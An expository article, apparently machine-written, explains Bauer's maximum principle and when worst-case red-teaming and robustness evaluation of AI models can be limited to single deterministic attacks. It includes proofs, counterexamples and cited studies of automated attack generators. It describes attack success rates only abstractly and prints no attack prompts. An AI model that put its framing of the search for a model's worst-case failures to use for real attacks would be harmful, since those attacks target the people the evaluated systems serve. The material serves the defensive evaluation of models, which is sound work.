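# When a worst-case evaluation can be limited to deterministic adversaries: Bauer's maximum principle in red-teaming and robust evaluation

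## Deterministic and randomised tests of a fixed model

Worst-case evaluation measures how badly an AI model can perform when an adversary picks the test. The adversary may be a person who writes prompts to get a chatbot to help with a crime, or a program that alters the pixels of an image until a classifier mislabels it. Developers call this kind of deliberate testing red-teaming. The adversary can also stand for a change that nobody intends, such as a shift in a hospital's patients toward a population on which the model performs badly.

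To find the worst case, an evaluator has to search the space of tests available to the adversary. This space is much larger if the adversary can randomise, because it then includes every probabilistic mixture of attacks as well as each single attack. Bauer's maximum principle, which Heinz Bauer published in 1958, gives conditions under which the evaluator can skip nearly all of this space, because some extreme point, often a single deterministic attack, does at least as much damage as any other point.

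Automated red-teaming often uses randomised attackers. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to write attacks on language models, and compares it with other attackers by average attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Such a rate is an estimate, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, and the quantity it estimates depends on a threat model that specifies a distribution over attacks. Changing the distribution can change the rate even if the model under test stays the same. An evaluator who cares about the worst case wants to know which distribution gives the highest rate, and whether they need to search over distributions to find that rate.

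### The evaluator's problem

Fix a model $f$. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the uncertainty set, meaning the set of attacks or test distributions that the evaluator allows the adversary to choose from. For each test distribution $Q$ in it, let $R(Q)$ be the risk, a single number for how badly the model does under $Q$. The evaluator wants

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} R(Q),$$

where the supremum is the smallest number that no $R(Q)$ exceeds. It is the same as the maximum if some $Q$ actually reaches it. The usual choice for $R$ is the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)]$. Here $X$ is an input, $Y$ the correct answer and $\ell$ a penalty for the model's output. In red-teaming the penalty is typically 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, so the expected loss is the model's failure rate.

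Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, pose the problem in this form and illustrate it with a model that diagnoses a disease. The model uses a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result if there is one. Doctors order tests mostly for people who look ill, so the order itself is evidence of disease, and a change in testing policy can make the model less accurate. With no limit on the change, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick one. No hospital would do this, so the worst-case figure is of little use in deciding whether to deploy the model. The choice of $\mathcal{Q}$ therefore matters at least as much as the optimisation over it.

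In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) use a different uncertainty set, in which the adversary can choose any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the original population. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they suggest $\alpha = 5\%$, because that is the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over in the data. The evaluator can also set a tolerable loss and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which the loss on the worst subpopulation stays within that limit.

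In all of these cases, the adversary sees the finished model and then chooses an attack. The defender does not retrain the model or switch to another defence in response.

### Mixtures, extreme points and the shape of the risk

Sampling from the mixture $(1-\lambda)Q_1+\lambda Q_2$ means drawing an attack from $Q_2$ with probability $\lambda$ and from $Q_1$ otherwise. Mixing does not combine the attacks themselves, so under an even mixture of two prompts, the adversary sends one whole prompt or the other, each with probability $1/2$.

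A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points (Border 2019, *Convex sets and functions*). A solid triangle and an interval are convex, but a crescent is not. For an uncertainty set, convexity means that an adversary who may use either $Q_1$ or $Q_2$ may also toss a coin to choose between them.

An extreme point of a convex set is a member that is not a mixture of two other members. The closed interval from 0 to 1 has two extreme points, 0 and 1. A triangle has three, its corners. Border (2019) notes in *Convex hulls* that every point on a disc's circumference is extreme. An open interval has no extreme points, since every point in it lies between two others.

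A point mass is a distribution that puts all its probability on one attack. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution over some list of attacks, its extreme points are exactly the point masses. A point mass is extreme because a mixture of two different distributions always leaves more than one attack possible. In this case, checking the extreme points means checking the attacks one at a time.

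Whether checking the extreme points is enough depends on how the risk behaves between them. The risk is convex in the distribution if

$$R\big((1-\lambda)Q_1+\lambda Q_2\big)\le(1-\lambda)R(Q_1)+\lambda R(Q_2)$$

for all $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ in the set and all $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Over an interval, the graph of a convex function is a bowl or a straight line, and it never rises above the chord between two of its points. Quasiconvexity asks for less: the value at a mixture must not exceed the larger of the values at its two parts. A curve that climbs in an S shape from left to right is quasiconvex without being convex. A hill with its summit in the middle is neither, and on such a hill the ends of the interval are the wrong place to look. Expected loss satisfies the inequality with equality, because the average over a mixture is the same mixture of the averages. Mathematicians call such a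 function affine.

Two more conditions concern whether a worst case exists. A set is compact if every sequence in it (in general, every net, a generalised sequence) has a cluster point in the set, meaning a point that the sequence keeps returning arbitrarily close to. The interval from 0 to 1 without its endpoints is not compact, because the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on converges to 1, which is outside the interval. Adding both endpoints makes it compact. For sets of distributions, convergence here means weak convergence, in which the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under the limit distribution. For example, the point masses at 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on converge weakly to the point mass at 1.

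A function is upper semicontinuous if its value at a limit is at least the limit of its values along the way, so it can jump up at the limit but not drop. Suppose an attack with strength $t$ in $[0,1]$ causes loss $t$ when $t<1$, but trips a filter at full strength and causes no loss. The set of strengths is compact, but the loss is not upper semicontinuous, and the adversary can get arbitrarily close to the supremum of 1 without reaching it. If the loss were instead 0 below full strength and 1 at full strength, it would be upper semicontinuous, and $t=1$ would be the worst attack.

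### Three attacks

None of this machinery is necessary in the simplest case. Suppose an evaluator has three attacks against a chatbot, and the chatbot fails against them in 10%, 22% and 30% of attempts. An adversary who uses them with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ achieves a failure rate of

$$R(p)=0.10\,p_1+0.22\,p_2+0.30\,p_3\;\le\;0.30\,(p_1+p_2+p_3)=0.30.$$

Using all three attacks equally often gives a failure rate of about 20.7%. Using the third attack half the time and the others a quarter each gives 23%. No mixture exceeds 30%, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. The possible mixtures fill a triangle with one attack at each corner, and the failure rate forms a tilted plane above it, so its highest point is at a corner. If two attacks tied at 30%, every mixture of just those two would also reach 30%, so a mixture can be among the worst choices, but at least one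 single attack always is.

The same arithmetic applies to an attack generator, a language model that produces a different attack on each call. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o generate 384 distinct attacks and ran each one 50 times against a target application also built on GPT-4o. Many of the success rates clustered near zero, and a smaller group of attacks did much better. The generator's ordinary success rate, with one try per attack, converges to the mean of these individual rates, so it underestimates the worst case whenever the attacks differ in strength. The highest observed rate is probably too high, because with only 50 trials per attack, chance can easily lift one of 384 attacks above its true rate. An evaluator should run that attack again before reporting its rate as the worst case.

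A deterministic attack can still have a random outcome, because language models usually sample their answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Their "worst-query risk" is the largest of these probabilities among the queries sampled, which in the example would be 30%. They distinguish it from aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of $n$ queries succeeds:

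$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is now the elicitation probability of query $i$. An adversary who tries all three attacks in turn, with independent outcomes, succeeds at least once with probability $1-0.90\times0.78\times0.70$, or about 51%. This does not contradict the 30% limit, because trying everything in turn is a different thing from mixing. The adversary has been allowed three attempts where the earlier comparison allowed one. Once the evaluator counts a whole sequence of three prompts as one attack, the old argument applies again, and the best sequence (here the third attack three times, for about 66%) is again deterministic. Chouldechova and colleagues make the corresponding point about published results: a one-shot rate and a best-of-many rate measure different quantities, and comparing them shows little about which attack is stronger.

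### Distributions over attacks and sets of inputs

Two convex sets are often confused here. The first is the set of distributions over attacks, whose extreme points are single attacks. The second is the set of inputs or perturbations that the attacks come from. If an attacker may change each pixel of an image by at most a fixed amount, the allowed perturbations form a box (a square for two pixels). The extreme points of the box are its corners, where every pixel changes by the full amount.

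Suppose an attacker can change the brightness of an image by any amount $t$ between −1 and 1, and a classifier fails exactly when $t$ is between 0.3 and 0.5 inclusive. The attack $t=0.4$ always works, so the attacker gains nothing from randomising, and the point mass on 0.4 is an extreme point of the set of distributions. But 0.4 is not an endpoint of the interval, so an evaluator who tried only −1 and 1 would see no failures and pass the classifier. If the loss were $t^2$, which is convex in $t$, testing the endpoints would be enough.

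So the reduction to single attacks requires no convexity of the loss in the input. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) prove a version of it in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. Their attacker may move each input $x$ to a random point within distance $\varepsilon$ of it, leaving the label $y$ alone. Write $P$ for the original data distribution and $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$ for the set of all distributions the attacker can produce this way. They show that this set is convex and compact, and that against a fixed classifier

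$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(x',y)]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell(x',y)\Big],$$

where $\ell(x',y)$ is the classifier's loss on the altered input $x'$ and $d$ measures distance. The right-hand side describes an attacker who moves each input to one chosen point. The reason is the three-attack argument, repeated for every input: the average loss over nearby points cannot exceed the largest loss among them. "Deterministic" here means a fixed rule from inputs to altered inputs. The resulting test distribution is still random, since the original inputs are.

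Their theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. A count of errors meets these conditions if the classifier is a neural network with continuous activation functions, but it is usually far from convex in the pixels. Searching only the corners of the box needs a separate justification.

A similar confusion can arise when a few parameters describe the shift. In the laboratory example of Thams and colleagues, two parameters determine how often healthy and sick patients get tested. The expected loss is not concave in these parameters, so a local search for the worst case can stop at the wrong peak, but the loss is still affine in the distribution. Averaging two settings of the parameters gives a different distribution from tossing a coin to choose between the two testing policies, and there may be no setting of the parameters that produces the same distribution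 as the coin toss.

### Two attacks that an average does not settle

Suppose attack A causes a loss of 10 with probability 5% and no loss otherwise, while attack B always causes a loss of 5. The expected loss is 0.5 for A, 5 for B, and somewhere in between for any mixture of the two. But an evaluator may have good reason to care about rare large losses, and only A can cause a loss of 10. Such an evaluator might report value-at-risk, for example the loss level exceeded in only 10% of cases, or conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. For measures like these, we can no longer use the argument about averages to determine whether a coin toss between A and B can be riskier than both.

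Bauer's principle extends that argument to any upper semicontinuous convex risk on a compact convex set, for which, in the statement of Border (2019), in *Extreme sets*, at least one maximiser is an extreme point. An evaluator who wants to conclude that deterministic attacks are enough can still go wrong in four ways:

- The extreme points may not be deterministic. A subpopulation that must contain at least 20% of all patients cannot consist of one patient in a large hospital, however badly the model treats that patient.
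- The risk may not be convex, or even quasiconvex, in the distribution, which is the open question about A and B.
- The maximum may not exist, as with the attack that trips a filter at full strength.
- The adversary may have to move first. Meunier and colleagues show that an attacker who commits before the classifier is chosen can do better by randomising, since a defender who knows a fixed attack can pick a classifier that resists it.

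## The maximum principle and its proof

The full statement of Bauer's principle also includes a condition on the space containing the uncertainty set. This condition has not come up so far because any finite list of attacks satisfies it automatically.

> Let $K$ be a nonempty compact convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff space, and let $R$ be a convex, upper semicontinuous function on $K$. Then at least one extreme point of $K$ maximises $R$ over $K$.

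A space is Hausdorff if any two different points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. It is locally convex if every neighbourhood of a point contains a convex neighbourhood of that point. Ordinary space of any finite dimension has both properties.

Bauer published the theorem in *Minimalstellen von Funktionen und Extremalpunkte* (1958). The title refers to minima, but the minimum and maximum versions are equivalent. If $R$ is convex and upper semicontinuous, then $-R$ is concave and lower semicontinuous and has a minimiser among the extreme points.

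Earlier results had shown how extreme points generate a convex set. Hermann Minkowski proved that every point of a compact convex set in three dimensions is a mixture of extreme points, and in 1916 Ernst Steinitz extended this to any finite number of dimensions. Krein and Milman (1940), in *On extreme points of regular convex sets*, extended the result to certain infinite-dimensional spaces, where every point is a mixture of extreme points or a limit of such mixtures. Ribarska and Troyanski (2017), in *Krein-Mil’man theorem after Prof. Tagamlitzki*, date the modern version, which covers all locally convex spaces, to Kelley in 1951. In the 1950s Gustave Choquet developed a theory, which Peifer surveys, that represents a point as an average over a probability distribution on extreme points.

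### The proof in finitely many dimensions

Simon's *Extreme points and the Krein–Milman theorem* shows how to write any point $z$ of an $n$-dimensional compact convex set as a mixture of at most $n+1$ extreme points. A line from any extreme point through $z$ leaves the set at a point on a face of lower dimension, such as a side of a triangle. We repeat the construction for that exit point within its face until only extreme points remain.

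Bauer's principle then takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned} z&=\lambda_1e_1+\dots+\lambda_ke_k,\\ R(z)&\le\lambda_1R(e_1)+\dots+\lambda_kR(e_k)\\ &\le\max_i R(e_i). \end{aligned}$$

Here the $e_i$ are extreme points, and the weights $\lambda_i$ are positive and add up to 1. The first line follows from the theorem of Minkowski and Steinitz, the second from the convexity of $R$, and the third from the averaging argument in the three-attack example. If $z$ maximises $R$, then so does at least one $e_i$.

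For example, suppose an evaluator measures how often a chatbot leaks private data and how often it helps with a crime, and reports the higher of the two rates as the risk. Attack 1 causes leaks in 40% of attempts and criminal help in 10%, so its risk is 40%. Attack 2 causes leaks in 10% and criminal help in 30%, so its risk is 30%. If the adversary chooses between them by a fair coin toss, leaks occur in 25% of attempts and criminal help in 20%, so the risk is 25%. With this convex risk, mixing the attacks leaves the adversary worse off than using either one alone.

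The same proof covers quasiconvex risks, because quasiconvexity gives $R(z)\le\max_i R(e_i)$ directly, without the middle line. This argument is all the theory an evaluator needs when the list of attacks is finite.

### The general proof

If attacks vary continuously, like the changes in brightness in the first section, the distributions over them form an infinite-dimensional set. The uniform distribution over brightness levels is a limit of finite mixtures of point masses, but no such mixture equals it. The three-line proof does not extend to such limits, because it would need the risk at a limit to be at most the limit of the risks, and upper semicontinuity guarantees only that it is at least that.

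The standard proof avoids the limit. It starts with the set of all maximisers and shrinks it until one point is left. Border gives the full proof, and *Bauer's Maximum Principle for Quasiconvex Functions* (Ball, 2023) sketches it in three steps.

The proof uses extremal sets. A subset $A$ of $K$ is extremal if, whenever a point of $A$ lies strictly between two points of $K$, both of those points are also in $A$. In a solid square, each side and each corner is extremal. A diagonal is not, because the centre of the square also lies between the two corners that the diagonal misses. If an extremal set has only one point, that point is an extreme point.

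Step one is to show that the set $E$ of maximisers is nonempty, closed and extremal. An upper semicontinuous function on a compact set has a maximum, $M$, and the points that reach it form a closed set. Now suppose a maximiser $z$ is the mixture $(1-\lambda)a+\lambda b$ of two points of $K$, with $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. Then

$$M=R(z)\le(1-\lambda)R(a)+\lambda R(b)\le M,$$

which is possible only if $R(a)=R(b)=M$. So $a$ and $b$ are maximisers too. This is useful to an evaluator in its own right: if the risk is convex and a randomised attack is among the worst, then so is every single attack that it uses with positive probability.

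The second step is to find a minimal nonempty, closed, extremal subset $E_0$ of $E$. Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, guarantees that one exists if the intersection of every nested family of such subsets is also nonempty, closed, and extremal. The intersection is nonempty by compactness. It is extremal because if one of its points lies strictly between $a$ and $b$, then $a$ and $b$ belong to every set in the family.

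Step three shows that $E_0$ has only one point. Suppose it had two, $a$ and $b$. The Hahn–Banach theorem provides a continuous linear function $g$ with $g(a)>g(b)$. Let $F$ be the set of points of $E_0$ where $g$ is largest. $F$ is nonempty and closed, and it is smaller than $E_0$ because it excludes $b$. It is also extremal. If a point $z$ of $F$ lies between two points of $K$, both are in $E_0$, since $E_0$ is extremal. The value $g(z)$ is then a weighted average of two values that cannot exceed it, so both equal it and both points lie in $F$. The existence of $F$ contradicts the choice of $E_0$ as a smallest set. Hence $E_0$ consists of a single extreme point, which maximises $R$ because it belongs to $E$.

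As Ball points out, the convexity of the risk is needed only in step one. Upper semicontinuity is also used there, to ensure that the maximum exists and the set of maximisers is closed. All three steps use compactness, since $g$ also needs a compact set to reach its maximum. Local convexity is needed only for the Hahn–Banach theorem at the end. The hypotheses can be relaxed somewhat. For the sum of a lower and an upper semicontinuous convex function, *Remarks on the Γ-regularization of Non-convex and Non-semi-continuous Functions* (2016) proves that the supremum over the extreme points still equals the supremum over the whole set, though it may not be attained.

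Zorn's lemma shows that a smallest set exists but gives no way to find it. *Extension of the Bauer's Maximum Principle for Compact Metrizable Sets* (Bachir, 2018) avoids the lemma when convergence in $K$ can be described by a distance. In that case, for every nonempty closed subset of $K$, some continuous affine function reaches its maximum over the subset at exactly one point. Applying this result to the set of maximisers gives an extreme point in one step. The set of distributions over a compact range of attacks, such as an interval of brightness levels, meets Bachir's condition.

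### Quasiconvex risks

Suppose a developer will withhold a model if its failure rate is at least 20%, and the evaluator records the risk as 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Attack 1 succeeds in 10% of attempts and attack 2 in 30%. An adversary who uses attack 2 with probability $t$, and attack 1 otherwise, succeeds in $10+20t$ percent of attempts, so the risk is 1 whenever $t\ge 1/2$.

This risk is quasiconvex and upper semicontinuous but not convex. Its maximisers are the values of $t$ from 1/2 to 1. They do not form an extremal set, because $t=1/2$ lies between 0 and 1 and $t=0$ is not a maximiser. Attack 2 blocks the release, and so does a coin toss between the two attacks, but attack 1 does not.

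For quasiconvex risks, step one gives only

$$M=R(z)\le\max\{R(a),R(b)\}\le M,$$

so at least one of $a$ and $b$ is a maximiser. Ball calls a set with this weaker property semi-extremal. Equivalently, the points of $K$ outside the set form a convex set, as the values of $t$ below 1/2 do in the example.

Step two still holds after this change. Suppose a point in the intersection of a nested family lies between $a$ and $b$. If $a$ were missing from one set in the family and $b$ from another, the smaller of those two sets would contain neither, which contradicts its being semi-extremal. So at least one of $a$ and $b$ belongs to every set.

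Step three fails here. Take $g(t)=-t$ in the example. Among the maximisers of the risk, $g$ is largest at $t=1/2$, so the cut keeps the coin toss and discards attack 2, the only extreme point that maximises the risk. The cut worked for convex risks because both ends of a segment through $E_0$ had to lie in $E_0$. Now one end can lie outside $E_0$, where $g$ may be larger.

Ball replaces the cut with an argument in two cases. If $E_0$ is fully extremal and has at least two points, local convexity provides a convex open region that contains one of them and excludes another. Removing that region from $E_0$ leaves a smaller closed set, which is still semi-extremal because any segment with both ends in the removed region lies entirely within it.

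If $E_0$ is not extremal, there are a point $a$ outside it, a point $b$ inside it and a weight $\lambda$ such that $\lambda a+(1-\lambda)b$ is also inside. Ball then defines

$$E_0'=\{z\in K:\lambda a+(1-\lambda)z\in E_0\}.$$

$E_0'$ contains the points that land in $E_0$ after moving a fraction $\lambda$ of the way toward $a$. Every such point was already in $E_0$, since at least one end of the segment must be in $E_0$ and $a$ is not. $E_0'$ is closed and semi-extremal, and it contains $b$. It is also strictly smaller than $E_0$, because repeated moves from $b$ toward $a$ eventually leave the closed set $E_0$, and the last point before they leave is in $E_0$ but not in $E_0'$. In the example, let $a$ be $t=0$, $b$ be $t=1$ and $\lambda$ be 1/4. The interval from 1/2 to 1 then shrinks to the interval from 2/3 to 1, closer to attack 2. Either way, this contradicts the choice of $E_0$ as a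 smallest set, so $E_0$ can have only one point.

Ball writes that the result seems to have been known already, but that a complete proof was hard to find. A 1975 textbook by Holmes states it without proof. *Optimization Of Quasi-convex Function Over Product Measure Sets* (2019), by Stenger, Gamboa and Keller, also states it, and the version published in 2021 refers to a proof for convex functions in Choquet's lectures. Ball objects that one claim in that proof fails for functions that are only quasiconvex. In the 1960s, Pryce and others had proved the key lemma, that every nonempty closed semi-extremal subset of $K$ contains an extreme point, but without mentioning Bauer's principle.

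Valvassori Bolgè (2026), in *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, also misreads the result, crediting Ball with the stronger theorem that the maximisers of a quasiconvex function form a face of the set. The release threshold above is a counterexample, because a face is extremal and the threshold's set of maximisers is not. The error does not affect the result an evaluator needs, that some extreme point is a maximiser.

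### Uncertainty sets that are not convex

Bauer's original version did not require $K$ to be convex, according to Ball, and the proof for convex risks never uses the convexity of $K$. Without it, the inequality that defines a convex risk has to hold only for mixtures in $K$. The definition of an extreme point stays the same. In a crescent, for instance, the extreme points are those on the outer edge. The principle can therefore apply to an adversary who can use some mixtures of attacks but not others.

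For quasiconvex risks, the set must be convex. Bereanu claimed in 1974 to have proved otherwise, but Haberl refuted this with a planar counterexample in *Maximization of generalized convex functionals in locally convex spaces* (2005). Six points are enough for such a counterexample. Let $K$ consist of three inner points and three outer points, with risks as follows.

| Inner point (risk 1) | Midpoint of this inner point | and this outer point (risk 0) |
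| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, −1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |

Every inner point lies between two other points of $K$, so the only extreme points are the three outer ones. An evaluator who tested only those would find no risk. Yet the risk is quasiconvex on $K$. No inner point lies on a segment between two outer points, so whenever a point with risk 1 lies between two others, at least one of those two also has risk 1.

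A convex risk could not behave like this. If (0, 0) were a maximiser, then (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would also have to be maximisers, because (0, 0) is their midpoint, and (−1, 0) is extreme. Making the set convex also removes the problem. A quasiconvex risk that is 0 at the three outer points is at most 0 on the whole solid triangle they form, which contains the inner points.

### Why the space must be locally convex

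Some compact convex sets have no extreme points. Roberts constructed the first in *A compact convex set with no extreme points* (1977), settling what *An example of J.W. Roberts of a convex compact subset* (Mankiewicz, 1976) called a well-known problem. On such a set, the conclusion of Bauer's principle fails even for a constant risk, because every point is a maximiser and none is extreme.

Border places an example of Roberts's in the space $L_{1/2}[0,1]$. It consists of functions on the interval from 0 to 1, with the distance between two functions $u$ and $v$ given by

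$$d(u,v)=\int_0^1|u(s)-v(s)|^{1/2}\,ds.$$

Under this distance, the average of functions close to zero can be far from zero. Divide the interval into 100 equal pieces, and for each piece take the function that equals 100 there and 0 elsewhere. Each of these functions is at distance $\sqrt{100}/100=0.1$ from the zero function, but their average is the constant function 1, which is at distance 1. With more pieces, the individual functions come as close to zero as desired, while their average is still the constant function 1. So small neighbourhoods of zero do not contain convex neighbourhoods of zero, and the space is not locally convex.

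The Hahn–Banach step fails by the same calculation. A continuous linear function $g$ must be close to 0 on all the narrow functions, and therefore on their average. The average stays the same however narrow the functions are, so $g$ must be exactly 0 there. This argument works for every function in the space, so every continuous linear function is 0 everywhere and cannot separate two points.

Evaluators who work with distributions over attacks do not have to worry about this. Under weak convergence, a basic neighbourhood of a distribution $P$ contains every $Q$ for which a few chosen averages are close to their values under $P$:

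$$\left|\mathbb{E}_Q[h_i]-\mathbb{E}_P[h_i]\right|<\varepsilon,\qquad i=1,\dots,m,$$

where each $h_i$ is a bounded continuous function. If two distributions satisfy these inequalities, so does any mixture of them, so the neighbourhood is convex. Simon also shows that if the space of attacks is compact, then so is the set of all probability distributions on it. An evaluator who restricts that set further still has to check that the restricted set is closed.

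### Finding the worst extreme point

Bauer's principle allows other maximisers, and some may be mixtures, as with the tied attacks in the first section. Bachir shows that, in the same setting of compact convex sets with a notion of distance, most convex upper semicontinuous functions have a single maximiser, which is an extreme point. "Most" here means that an arbitrarily small change to any such function is enough to break a tie. Ties can still easily occur in practice, because several strong attacks can all reach a 100% success rate.

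Another of Bachir's results applies when an evaluator reports several convex risks for the same model. If some test distribution is the worst for all of them at once, then some extreme point is too. Such a shared worst case may not exist, because different risks may be highest under different attacks.

A search for the maximum can also stop in the wrong place. *Local maximum points of explicitly quasiconvex functions* (Bagdasar and Popovici, 2014) proves that, for a class of functions between convex and quasiconvex, any local maximum in the interior of the set is a global minimum. In this class, if the values at two points differ, the value at any point strictly between them is below the larger one. Every convex function has this property. So if a search stalls at an interior point because no small change to the test raises the risk, that test has the lowest risk in the entire set.

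Local maxima on the boundary can mislead too. Consider a network of four nodes in a ring, each linked to the next, and the function

$$R(x)=\tfrac14\left[(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_2-x_3)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2+(x_4-x_1)^2\right]$$

on the cube where each $x_i$ is between −1 and 1. The function is convex because it is a sum of squares of linear functions. At the corner $(1,1,-1,-1)$ its value is 2, and every small move within the cube lowers it. Flipping the sign of any single coordinate leaves the value at 2, so a search that moves only when it sees an improvement stays put. The maximum is 4, at the corner $(1,-1,1,-1)$.

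With four coordinates, an evaluator can check all 16 corners. But a cube with $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners, as Simon notes, and even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions and about $10^{236}$ corners. No method is likely to avoid this difficulty for all convex functions. One such function is the sum of $\tfrac14(x_i-x_j)^2$ over the links of any network. By Bauer's principle, some corner of the cube maximises the sum. Each corner splits the nodes into two groups, those with $x_i=1$ and those with $x_i=-1$, and the sum counts the links between the groups. Maximising the sum therefore means finding the split that cuts the most links, which is the maximum cut problem.

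Richard Karp showed in *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems* (1972) that a yes-or-no version of this problem is NP-complete when the links carry different weights. Garey, Johnson and Stockmeyer proved the same in *Some Simplified NP-Complete Graph Problems* (1976) for the unweighted version, which asks whether some split cuts at least a given number of links. A fast algorithm for either version would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Maximising a convex function over a cube is at least as hard, since any method that does so would also solve maximum cut. So unless P equals NP, no algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows polynomially with its size.

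Particular cases can still be easy. If the function is affine, the evaluator can set each coordinate to 1 or −1 according to the sign of its coefficient, which takes 784 decisions for the small image. If the set consists of all distributions over a list of $N$ attacks, $N$ evaluations are enough for any quasiconvex risk. But $N$ may be enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, gives about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens. Bauer's principle lets the evaluator ignore mixtures of these prompts, but it does not make the worst single prompt easier to find.

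## Which test distributions are extreme points

Limiting the adversary's distributions, for example with a budget or a minimum subpopulation size, changes the extreme points, and some of the new ones may be random. The evaluator therefore has to find the extreme points of the particular uncertainty set before replacing the set with a list of deterministic tests.

### All distributions over a set of attacks

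The extreme points are the point masses not only for a finite list of attacks but also for nearly every infinite set of attacks. Suppose a distribution $Q$ gives some set $A$ of attacks a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Then

$$Q=Q(A)\,Q(\cdot\mid A)+\big(1-Q(A)\big)\,Q(\cdot\mid A^c),$$

where $Q(\cdot\mid A)$ is the distribution of the attack given that it lies in $A$, and $A^c$ contains all the other attacks. The two conditional distributions are different, so $Q$ is a proper mixture and not extreme. An extreme distribution must therefore give every set of attacks a probability of either 0 or 1.

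*Extreme points and faces in the moment problem* (Henrion, Kružík and Weis, 2026) lists conditions under which an extreme distribution must be a point mass. One is that the attacks form a separable metric space, which covers both images stored as lists of numbers and prompts made of finitely many tokens. The known exceptions are artificial. One is a distribution on the real line that assigns probabilities only to countable sets, which get 0, and to sets with a countable complement, which get 1. It is extreme but gives no single number a positive probability.

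### Mixtures of fixed groups

Sometimes a test combines several fixed groups, such as comments in different languages, and the adversary controls only their proportions. If the groups have distributions $P_1,\dots,P_K$, the uncertainty set consists of all mixtures $\lambda_1P_1+\dots+\lambda_KP_K$. Every extreme point of this set is one of the $P_k$. A group may not be extreme if it is a mixture of others, as "all European languages" would be in a list that also contains each of those languages. Testing a group that is not extreme is unnecessary but harmless.

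These extreme points are deterministic only in the choice of group, since the test still draws a random comment from within it. *Extreme points of sets of probability measures and φ-divergences* (Bauch, Nendel and Sgarabottolo, 2026) gives an example with two densities, $2x$ and $2(1-x)$, for $x$ between 0 and 1. We can read these as the distributions of image brightness from two cameras. Their mixtures form a line segment, and its extreme points are the two cameras' distributions, even though each camera produces brightness levels across the whole range.

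A recent worst-group evaluation comes from Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*. They tested the language model Gemma 3 12B on three classification tasks and scored it by balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracies on the two possible labels. With the starting prompt, the lowest scores were:

| Task | Groups | Worst group | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
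| Detecting toxic comments (CivilComments) | 8 identities mentioned | white | 66.5% |
| Detecting contradictions (MultiNLI) | 10 genres | verbatim | 83.8% |
| Detecting toxic comments in several languages | 6 languages | Amharic | 72.1% |

Every group had the same number of examples of each label, apart from a few unreadable answers that were dropped. Balanced accuracy is therefore almost the same as ordinary accuracy, and the score on a mixture of groups is the weighted average of the groups' scores. So the 33.5% error rate on the worst CivilComments group is also about the highest that any mixture of the eight groups could produce.

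It is less certain that this group is really the worst. When Marchenko and Somov redrew the CivilComments test examples at random, the same identity came out worst in fewer than half of the draws. On the other two tasks, the worst group stayed the same in about nine in ten draws. The lowest of several noisy scores is also too low on average, for the same reason that the highest success rate among 384 attacks was probably too high.

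The worst group can also change when the developer changes the system. One new prompt raised accuracy on Amharic by 6.1 percentage points, but German then became the worst language, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points. An evaluator who kept testing only Amharic would have overstated the worst-case improvement.

### Limits on averages

Suppose three attacks use 1, 3 and 5 units of a resource per attempt and succeed in 10%, 30% and 60% of attempts. The adversary may randomise, but may use at most 3 units per attempt on average. This rules out using the third attack every time, so the best single attack is the second, which succeeds in 30% of attempts. An even mix of the first and third attacks also uses 3 units on average and succeeds in 35% of attempts.

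The even mix is an extreme point, so this result is consistent with Bauer's principle. Without the cost limit, the distributions over the three attacks form a triangle with one attack at each corner. The limit cuts off the third corner along a line from the second corner to the midpoint of the opposite side, which is the even mix. The remaining triangle has the first attack, the second attack and the even mix as its corners. The mix has the highest success rate of these because going from 3 to 5 units of cost adds 30 percentage points of success, while going from 1 to 3 adds only 20. If the second attack succeeded in 40% of attempts, its success rate would be higher than the mix's.

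Gerhard Winkler proved the general result in 1988. If the uncertainty set consists of all distributions that satisfy $n$ constraints on averages, every extreme point is a mixture of at most $n+1$ attacks. Alan Karr had proved a version for continuous constraints on compact metric spaces in 1983.

Bauch and colleagues derive the bound from a criterion that uses bounded densities. Let $\mathcal{M}$ consist of all probability distributions in some affine set, the analogue of a line or plane in any dimension. Fixing the values of $n$ averages gives a set of this kind. The criterion is that $P$ is an extreme point of $\mathcal{M}$ exactly when $\mathcal{M}$ contains no other distribution $Q$ with a bounded density relative to $P$, meaning that for some constant $C$,

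$$Q(A)\le C\,P(A)\quad\text{for every set of attacks }A.$$

With finitely many attacks, this condition on $Q$ just means that $Q$ uses no attack that $P$ does not use.

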